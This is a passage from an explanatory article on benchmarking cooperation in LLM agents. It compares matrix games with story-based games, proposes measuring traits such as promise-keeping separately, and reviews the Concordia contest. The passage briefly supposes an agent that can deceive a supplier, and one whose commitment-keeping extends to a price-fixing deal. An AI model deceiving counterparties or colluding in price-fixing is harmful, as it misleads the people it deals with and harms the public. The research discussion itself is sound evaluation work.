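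In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between cooperation with the bare matrix and cooperation in the stories is about 0.34 across all 14 models, but it means very little. Twelve models scored 0% with the matrix, so the figure depends on the other two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored 0% with the matrix but were at opposite extremes in the stories.

The correlation in Chicken is higher, at about 0.68, but it drops to about 0.2 without three small open models that did badly in at least one version. The bare game can identify some weak models but does little to distinguish between capable ones.

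*GT-HarmBench* defends two-player games partly by arguing that a failure in such a clean setting is informative. Its own results count against this for the matrix version, because most of the models that never cooperated there cooperated at least sometimes in the stories. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the stories involve wars, patients and power cuts, where failing to cooperate could harm the public, while a matrix of points contains nobody else to harm.

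These results are about differences between models. A matrix game might still correctly predict the effect of a change, such as making another meeting more likely, even if it can't predict how often a model will cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* can't test this because its games have only one round. A researcher could vary the chance of future business in a matrix game and a purchasing task, and see whether each model's behaviour changes in the same direction in both. The stories are also only text, and nobody has shown that behaviour in them predicts what an agent does with real money or real suppliers.

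### Measuring one property at a time

The researchers who doubt the value of more matrix games propose splitting cooperation into separate properties. The café owner's agent might treat the roaster badly because it gives no weight to the roaster's interests, breaks promises, misjudges how the roaster will react or fails to notice a deal that would suit both sides. These problems need different remedies, and a single cooperation rate doesn't show which of them an agent has.

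| Property | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|
| Willingness to help at a cost | Vary the cost to the agent's own task and the benefit to another agent |
| Keeping commitments | Let the agent make a promise, then raise the gain from breaking it |
| Modelling others | Ask it to predict how unfamiliar agents will respond, then check |
| Following norms | Place it in groups with different customs |
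| Finding mutual gains | Hide a deal that benefits everyone in a long negotiation |

The proposal distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive a supplier but never do so, and a useful evaluation would measure both the ability and the tendency. The proposal also requires two kinds of experiment. One measures how much of a property an agent has. The other changes that property, as the universalization prompt did in GovSim, to see what happens when agents interact.

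Testing one property in many small tasks makes the result depend less on any single wording, and a task about keeping a promise can look like ordinary work. But a property can depend on context just as much as cooperation does. For example, an agent might keep promises to people but break them to other agents.

Properties also combine. An agent that keeps its word will stick to a fishing quota, but it will also stick to a price-fixing deal.

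### What would show that it works better?

Some early evidence suggests that separate abilities matter. Piatti and colleagues tested their models on individual skills and found a correlation of 0.83 between the ability to form beliefs about other agents and how long the resource lasted. But stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation may reflect general ability.

The Concordia contest comes closer to a real test. Before it began, the organisers labelled each situation with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues later used these labels, along with the kind of situation and the agent's role, to predict scores they had held back. The predictions were more accurate overall than assuming that each agent would get its average score, although they were less accurate for some agents. A general-purpose statistical method predicted better than the one that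 estimated each agent's abilities. The labels were therefore useful, but the ability profiles did not make the predictions more accurate.

To test this convincingly, researchers would measure each agent's properties, its play in matrix games and its general ability, then publish predictions for new tasks with new partners before running them. The results would show that property-based evaluation is useful if its predictions were clearly more accurate than those from the matrix games and those from general ability alone. The tasks need to be new because the proposal lists more than two dozen properties. With only 15 models, a formula that uses every property could fit the known results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones.

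In a more demanding version, researchers would change one property of a model and predict the effect. For example, they could train one copy to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit it, leave another copy unchanged, and predict how many more deals the first would complete with suppliers. They would still need realistic simulations to check the predictions.
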